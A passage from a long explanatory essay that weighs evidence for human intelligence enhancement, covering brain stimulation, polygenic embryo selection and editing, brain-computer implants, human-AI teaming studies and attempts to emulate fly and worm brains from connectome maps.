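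Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials of this combination in healthy adults. Real stimulation added 0.19 standard deviations to working memory, or about 3 IQ points by a rough conversion. The gain was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on other working-memory tasks, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Someone who practises remembering letters with the current on may therefore get better at that and little else. However, there were too few trials to show that the two gains really differ. Wang and colleagues also judged only one of the 40 sets of results they assessed to be at low risk of bias.

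A related method, transcranial alternating current stimulation, uses a current that changes direction in time with one of the brain's own rhythms. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) also found small benefits across 56 studies with 1,797 participants. In the studies that recorded whether side effects occurred, nearly half the participants may have had some, such as tingling, itching or flickering lights. Participants who notice these may guess that the current is on and try harder, which would make the stimulation look more effective than it is.

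Researchers have long doubted whether tDCS results can be repeated. Minarik, Berger and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Sample Size for Reproducibility of tDCS Effects*, counted more than 500 articles on tDCS from 2015 alone, yet several studies had failed to find any benefit. Stimulation may also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn new numerical material but made them less able to use it automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect.

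Even if the average gains from methylphenidate and tDCS added up in full, they would total about 6 IQ points, and part of that would disappear within hours.

### How embryo selection works

After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic lets the embryos grow for some days, takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. It then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find variants that are more common in those with, say, higher test scores. The parents have the embryo with the best score implanted.

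The average gain over picking an embryo at random is the product of three numbers:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × spread among siblings × accuracy within families

The expected maximum is how far above average the best of *n* embryos is expected to be, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten, but only 2.51 for a hundred, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. Only embryos that could lead to a birth count towards *n*.

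The embryos vary less than the population does because they all have the same parents. Suppose that genes with additive effects account for half the variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15 squared, or 225, and those genes account for 112.5 of it. About half of that, 56.25, is variance among children of the same parents. Its square root gives a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points.

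Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the embryos' real genetic differences in the trait. It has to hold between siblings. A score can do well at comparing strangers partly because it picks up differences between families, such as wealth or ancestry, but these can't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated the gains from a perfect predictor (accuracy of 1), which does not exist. Selecting from ten embryos would add 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 IQ points, about as much as three years of Norwegian schooling.

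*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. The formula gives the same gain for ten embryos if the accuracy is about 0.22. The table shows how the gain in both cases changes with the number of embryos.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with an accuracy of 0.22 |
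|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 5.3 points |

A better predictor would therefore help much more than extra embryos. Selecting from ten embryos with a perfect predictor would give better results than selecting from a thousand with a poor one.

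These are averages, and a particular couple could easily be disappointed. With ten embryos and an accuracy of 0.22, the chosen embryo would have a lower genetic value for IQ than the couple's average embryo more than a third of the time. Karavani and colleagues studied height in large families with grown children and found that, in most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

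Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared schooling with a polygenic score for cognition in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of schooling made a larger difference to the children's intelligence than differences in the score had made since birth. The study tested the score, but did not test using it to select among one couple's embryos.

Companies have advertised larger gains. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that managers at the American company Heliospect Genomics had claimed, in secretly recorded conversations, that their method could add more than six IQ points. The company offered to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000. By the formula, a gain of six points needs an accuracy of about 0.32 with 100 embryos and 0.52 with ten. Researchers independent of the company could check such a claim by measuring how well the score predicts IQ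 differences between adult siblings who have taken the same test. They should use families whose data did not help to build the score. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores work best in populations like those that supplied the data, so a good result in one population would not guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere.

Testing siblings would still not show how selected children turn out. Polygenic screening of embryos is already on sale to IVF patients in some countries, mainly for disease. However, *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes it as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

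### Editing many genes at once

Embryo selection is limited to the genetic combinations that two parents produce, whereas editing could introduce variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the effects if doctors could safely edit several variants in an embryo. Editing ten would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that of coronary artery disease from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The risk of depression would fall much less, from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. Editing only five variants would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

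They did not model any cognitive trait, although they think it conceivable that editing could one day change intelligence on a large scale. The cholesterol result is a poor guide to how easy that would be, because it depends on rare variants with large protective effects, which almost everyone lacks. Most variants that influence complex traits change them by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation. If each edit changed one copy of such a variant and raised IQ by the full 1 per cent of a standard deviation (0.15 points), it would take 100 successful edits to add 15 points.

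Nobody can yet make that many precise changes in a human embryo. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and a mistake in an embryo could affect every cell of the future person and be passed on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked outside the national rules and went to prison.

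Even perfectly accurate editing tools would have to be aimed at the right variants. An association study may find that people with one variant score higher when the real cause is a neighbouring variant nearly always inherited with it. This matters little for selection, since the embryo carries both, but editing the wrong one does nothing for the trait and may do harm elsewhere. In the model by Visscher and colleagues, editing all ten variants for coronary disease lowered the risk 32-fold, but only about tenfold when they assumed that the two with the largest predicted effects were the wrong targets.

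Even a correctly identified variant may affect other traits. This is called pleiotropy, and it is the norm. A variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another, and one that raises test scores might also raise the risk of a disease. A variant's effect may also depend on a person's other genes and surroundings. An embryo with many edits might not survive.

### Iterated selection and minds beyond the human range

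Iterated selection would repeat embryo selection without waiting for anyone to be born. Laboratory workers would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and select again. Each round might take months instead of a human generation, though the final children would still need to grow up. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but this step remains unproven in humans.

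Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would add 130 IQ points. They called this an upper limit because repeated selection uses up the genetic variation it relies on. With an accuracy of 0.22, each round would add 2.5 points, so ten rounds would add at most 25, and probably fewer. The predictor would also become less accurate with each round, because the mixing of chromosomes separates the markers it uses from the variants that affect IQ.

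It isn't clear what 130 extra points would mean, because an IQ score shows where someone stands relative to other people. A score of 230 would be nearly nine standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to compare with and no test could measure it. The formula depends on the assumption that effects found among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has observed them.

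Animal breeding suggests that the assumption is not absurd. In a feeding experiment, a commercial strain of chicken from 2005 was more than four times as heavy at eight weeks as a strain from 1957, so selection can take a trait well beyond its original range. But breeders could weigh every generation and discard the failures. Fast-growing chickens are also prone to leg and heart trouble, and intelligence is harder to define than weight. A drug that helps students remember more words, or a genetic score that predicts slightly better test results, provides little evidence about how a brain would work with a combination of thousands of favourable variants that no living person has.

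## Trials of brain implants and of people working with AI

Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection are meant to improve the brain itself. Merging with AI would connect the brain to a machine that does part of the thinking, so advances in AI could also make the person more capable. Trials of brain implants measure how quickly people can exchange information with a computer. Experiments on human-AI teams test whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone.

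### From Licklider's partnership to Musk's implants

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would turn the hypotheses into models, run the calculations and draw the graphs.

In 1957, Licklider kept a record of his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think, such as looking up information or plotting data. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then saw what they meant in a few seconds. If a computer had done all this preparation, he could have thought through more than six times as many problems in the same time. The record covers only one person, and Licklider hoped he wasn't typical.

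Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together, but was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

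The engineer Douglas Engelbart took up the same programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to improve the whole system formed by a person and their language, tools and training, so that people could understand complex problems faster and solve some that had seemed insoluble. His laboratory later developed the computer mouse. In his 1993 essay on the end of the human era, Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. His suggestions included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

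In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted a much closer connection, in which tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would link neurons to computers. Nobody has built such robots. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected people to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

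Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Musk reasons that AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that it is much less clear how people would do this. Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a computer. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his claim of 30 October 2026 that Neuralink's output bandwidth will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

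### Implants that restore speech and movement

The fastest implants decode attempts to speak. A paralysed person tries to say a sentence, and electrodes record activity in the brain area that would normally move the lips and tongue. In the system that *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes, a program identifies one speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and language models turn the sequence of sounds into likely words. A synthetic voice then reads the sentence aloud.

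In 2023 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported decoding speech at 62 words a minute from a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The decoder used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got nearly a quarter of the participant's words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the record from that year as 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. For comparison, people average 36 words a minute when typing on a smartphone and 160 in conversation.

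Card and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the errors. Their participant, Casey Harrell, also had ALS. According to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024), his decoder reached 97.5 per cent accuracy and he used it in conversation for more than 248 hours. *A Lost Voice Regained* puts his average speed at 31.6 words a minute.

Neuralink announced in October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the figures come from one person and that the company has not published a peer-reviewed paper or described the test sentences. Other implants decode attempted finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a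 minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

| Implant | Words a minute | Words wrong | Chance that a ten-word sentence is fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech decoder, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 7% |
| Speech decoder, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 78% |
| Neuralink speech decoder, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 55% |
| Finger typing | 22 | 1.6% | 85% |

The chances in the last column are calculated as if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chances are probably somewhat higher, but a decoder that gets 94 per cent of words right can still make mistakes in a large share of sentences.

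Harrell has since shown that such an implant can be useful outside the laboratory. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used his at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, with caregivers setting it up. He rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences correct or mostly correct. In controlled tests the system got over 99 per cent of words right, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, and he has returned to full-time work.

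Cursor control has improved too. In 2017, three patients in a Stanford trial achieved between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implact*. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several of its 21 participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse, and one has exceeded it.

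All these trials restored abilities that patients had lost. Erler and Müller point out that controlling a device by thought is also a new capacity that most people don't have, but it hasn't made the patients better at reasoning or remembering. The closest result to cognitive enhancement comes from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity in 25 such patients as they learned lists of words, and stimulated the brain whenever the activity suggested that a patient was failing to memorise a word. The patients became about 15 per cent more likely to recall those words. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so a healthy person might gain less.

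No published trial appears to have improved a healthy person's cognition with an implant. Surgery can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage. A paralysed patient may accept those risks for the chance to speak, but a healthy volunteer has little reason to take them. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink plans to offer implants to healthy people by 2030.

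Merge Labs hopes to avoid the surgery. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. In its launch statement, quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by ultrasound. It thinks of the work "in decades rather than years". OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because it expects such interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI.

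The device database BCI.INTEL, in *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, lists Merge Labs' project as pre-clinical, with no published human data. UNIAN reports that the company is already testing patients with brain injuries, but gives no results. Merge Labs has made public only a plan and a list of methods, so nobody can yet compare the speed or accuracy of its device with that of the implants.

### What a faster link would change

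Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit of information, because a reader can often guess the next one. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other skilled activities. By comparison, the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

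The same method gives about 6 bits per second for Neuralink's 75 words a minute and about 13 for ordinary conversation. A faster implant would help patients a great deal, since they could talk at a normal speed again. But healthy speakers can already talk about as fast as most people can decide what to say. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even with an implant, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

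Suppose a researcher spends six minutes of every hour telling an AI what she wants, and the other 54 reading and thinking about its answers. An instant link would save her the six minutes, so she could do at most 11 per cent more work. Licklider could hope for a far larger gain because his computer would do the slow work itself, which didn't require a faster connection to his brain.

The same difficulty arises in sending information into the brain. Eyes already deliver far more information than anyone can use, so a device that wrote text straight into the brain might save some reading time, but the person would still have to understand the text.

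Advocates of merger can object that 10 bits per second describes only what people do, and that much more happens inside their heads. Someone who imagines a building has to describe or draw it, and an implant that read the image directly might save hours. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second, so an implant that controlled a whole robotic body would need to carry much more information than speech does. These are good reasons to build faster devices, but coordinating joints is mostly unconscious, and nobody has shown that people can imagine a building in full detail faster than they can express it.

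In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant. To get this figure, the company played tones to sheep and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity. The test shows how much information the implant can carry, but it cannot show how quickly a person could produce thoughts worth sending, because the sheep did not choose the tones.

This objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's proposal, because his cloud-connected cortex would do some of the thinking, not just transmit the results. But it would need far more than a faster version of today's devices. Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An added cortex would also have to write to the brain in a form the rest of the brain could use, and Harrell's implant only reads from it.

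### Whether people and AI do better together

People can already work with AI through a screen. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested how well they do it. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. That is about three times the average effect of methylphenidate, although the tasks were very different. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

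People who were better than the AI at a task did better still when they worked with it, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People and AI together did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but relatively few of the experiments tested this.

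A weaker partner finds it hard to help a more accurate one. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent accuracy, and a person can overrule it. Overruling helps only when the AI was wrong, which happens one time in ten. For most of her changes to be improvements, the answers she overrules must be wrong more than five times as often as the AI's answers overall. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, they must be wrong more than 50 times as often. Her task becomes harder as the AI improves, even if her own ability stays the same.

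The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, when AI was much weaker, but later trials have found similar problems. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when the experimenters gave them the full scenario. People who used the same models named one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people without them. The users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

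A faster brain link might have let the people in Bean's trial pass on more details, but it wouldn't have helped them judge which ones mattered.

Working with AI can improve people's work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas. Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. Adding AI therefore improved an individual's average score more than adding a colleague did, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference. The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show how much the person working with it contributed.

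People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The research organisation METR (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. A later METR experiment suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

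Chess provides a longer record of people working with computers than any of these trials. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were better at choosing which lines to examine and at comparing the programs' advice. Engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

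In chess, Licklider's interim stage therefore seems to have occurred and largely ended. Chess is easier for machines than running a company or choosing a research question because it has fixed rules and a clear goal. People may keep contributing for much longer where the goal itself is in dispute. But a merger that keeps pace with AI would have to keep the human part useful after the machine becomes better at the task, and the experiments give little sign that closer cooperation achieves this.

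### Losing the skills that partnership needs

People who rely on AI may also become less capable without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but scored 17 per cent lower than them on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

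Using AI may affect experienced professionals as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the difference.

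Such losses would matter less if the AI were always connected, just as few people worry that calculators have made them slower at long division. But checking an AI's work takes the knowledge people lose when they stop doing the work themselves. A person who had merged with a reliable AI might feel more capable every year while becoming less able to notice its mistakes.

### When the machine does most of the thinking

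Neuralink has tested a limited form of merger between a person and AI. Tesla Mag reports that a participant who has lost his speech can think "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. Neuralink presents this as an early example of what a faster link would make possible. The agent works from the participant's instruction, much as an assistant would after a phone call.

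Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person's own mind or body functions, from a tool. A calculator gives the right answer without making its user better at mathematics. By that standard the agent is a tool, and a more powerful agent connected to the same implant would still be a tool.

The AI's share of the work could grow from looking up facts to drafting plans, and eventually to suggesting what the person should want. Licklider noticed something similar in the automated systems of his day, where the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". He refused to call this symbiosis, because the people only did what engineers hadn't managed to automate. If Kurzweil's millionfold expansion came about, the biological brain would supply about a millionth of the combined mind, which might behave almost exactly as the AI would have behaved alone. Merger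 would then have gradually led to replacement, even though nobody died and each step looked like an improvement.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, sets out a theoretical model of this problem. An implant can add unlimited processing power, but Kitamura assumes that whatever makes a person's consent genuine must happen in the brain. The machine can help by supplying information, but the brain can process only a limited amount. Past a certain point, a more powerful machine therefore makes more decisions without increasing the number the person has genuinely agreed to. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and its owner spends eight hours reviewing them at one a minute, she can review 480, or less than 5 per cent.

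Kitamura suggests adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to enlarge the part that can consent, but assumes that larger organoids put personal identity at greater risk. Kitamura's model contains no data, and its main conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that only brain tissue can give consent.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if a process would count as part of the mind when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens outside. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. They considered the notebook part of Otto's memory, provided that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.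 On this view, the AI's thinking could become the person's own, so a growing share of machine processing would not mean that the person was being replaced.

The reply works best for simple aids. Otto's notebook contains what he put there, while an AI reaches its own conclusions and may act on them. A company can change the AI overnight, or run the same model for millions of customers who want different things. Clark and Chalmers allowed that other people's minds could be part of someone's extended mind, but an adviser's aims may still conflict with those of the person he advises.

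Under their condition of automatic trust, an AI might not be part of a person's mind if she checks everything it tells her, because she is treating it as an adviser. If she stops checking, it is more plausibly part of her mind, but she can no longer tell whether it serves her aims. The more closely she merges with the AI, the more her control over her own life would depend on how other people had built it.

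## Attempts to emulate brains

Someone who merged with an AI would still do part of their thinking with a biological brain, which nobody knows how to speed up. An upload's whole mind would run on a computer, so better hardware could in principle make the person think faster. Nobody has yet uploaded a person or any other animal, but researchers have mapped the wiring of a few small brains and tried to turn the maps into working models.

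### Scanning, translating and running

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) examines what it would take to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run it. Today's scanning methods destroy the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then has to trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimate how each part behaves.

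The plan doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. An emulator lets a laptop run games written for an old console by copying what the console's processor does at each step, and the emulator's programmer needn't know how the games work. Sandberg and Bostrom hope the same is true of brains. If researchers knew all of a brain's parts, how they connect and the local rules by which they change, a model built from that knowledge should behave like the original.

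An emulation has to behave like the original for the same reasons, so imitating the behavior is not enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

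It is less clear how much detail this would take. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels. At level 1, a program imitates mental functions without modelling any tissue. Level 4 represents individual neurons that fire when their input passes a threshold. Level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the experts thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought it might need level 8 or 9, at least at first.

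All these guesses assume that an emulation can ignore details below some level. Physicists can predict how a laser beam will grow or fade without following each atom, but they can't predict turbulence in a fluid without modelling its finest movements. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, no practical emulation will work.

### From the roundworm to the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published the first map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on photographs with coloured pens. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell.

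Almost 40 years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. Volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm in 2011, and its virtual worm can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way towards food. A Chinese model called BAAIWorm (2024) moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 neurons, about 45 per cent of the worm's total, and its makers adjusted the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

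In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The wiring also varies between worms, and two of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

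A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have scanned its whole brain but are still correcting errors the software made in tracing the neurons. However, a simple model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

Researchers have complete maps of the adult fruit fly brain. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. People spent 33 person-years correcting the map's first version, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2026) added a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body much as a spinal cord does.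 *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) had reported another fly map three months earlier.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a working model from the FlyWire map with little other information. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines much of how some simple reflexes work.

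The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS project published the map in 2025, and it includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
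| Roundworm, 1986 | 300 | 5,000 | 17 |
| Female fly's brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 50 million | 360 |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,000 | 125 million | 750 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | 4,400 |

The counts for the male fly come from Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The ratios are rough because teams count synapses in different ways, and many of the synapses in the mouse tissue belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie outside it. The largest comparable sample of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

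### A fly brain in a virtual body

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company as announcing, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. Its engineers combined existing models of the fly's brain, vision and body, and only some of the parts came from the fly's neural wiring.

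| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | The FlyWire map |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | A guess from each neuron's likely neurotransmitter |
| Properties of neurons and synapses | Shiu's simplified model |
| Vision | A separate model based on wiring and training, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Body | An X-ray scan of a fly, run in a physics program |
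| Leg movements in walking | Programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Effect of brain signals on speed and turning | Values that the engineers chose by hand |

The wiring matters most in deciding when the fly feeds or grooms. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons, and the signal has to travel through the mapped network to the neurons that trigger feeding. But the wiring doesn't move the legs. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, and Eon's engineers read the signals of only a handful. They compare this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine.

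Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded with what they called a "digital sphinx". They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body, then used trial and reward to train an artificial network to turn the model's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, although a worm has no legs and its brain is very unlikely to contain instructions for walking on six.

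The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. According to the article, Eon also used trial-and-reward training, whereas Eon describes imitation training and links set by hand. In both accounts, the walking pattern came from outside the fly's brain map, so realistic walking is not evidence of an upload.

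Scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* supported its warning but pointed out that Brunton's team had not tested a random network. A worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, and the training may have used them. The reviewers asked for versions with random or shuffled wiring. The same test would be useful for Eon's fly. If sugar still made the fly feed with its connections shuffled, the map would not be responsible for the behaviour.

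Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, shared his comment. Shiu, who now works at Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

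More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when members of the public used the map of the male fly to make virtual flies play video games. The neuroscientist Mineault found that most of the projects whose code he could inspect had no working loop from the senses to movement. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it had learnt one song and could not play others. In several projects, a flexible program on top of the map did the learning, which made the map almost irrelevant.

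### What a human brain would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres. The workshop experts thought a scan would need voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues use cubes 10 nanometres across, which have nearly the same volume. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such cubes, so the whole brain contains 1.4 × 10²¹.

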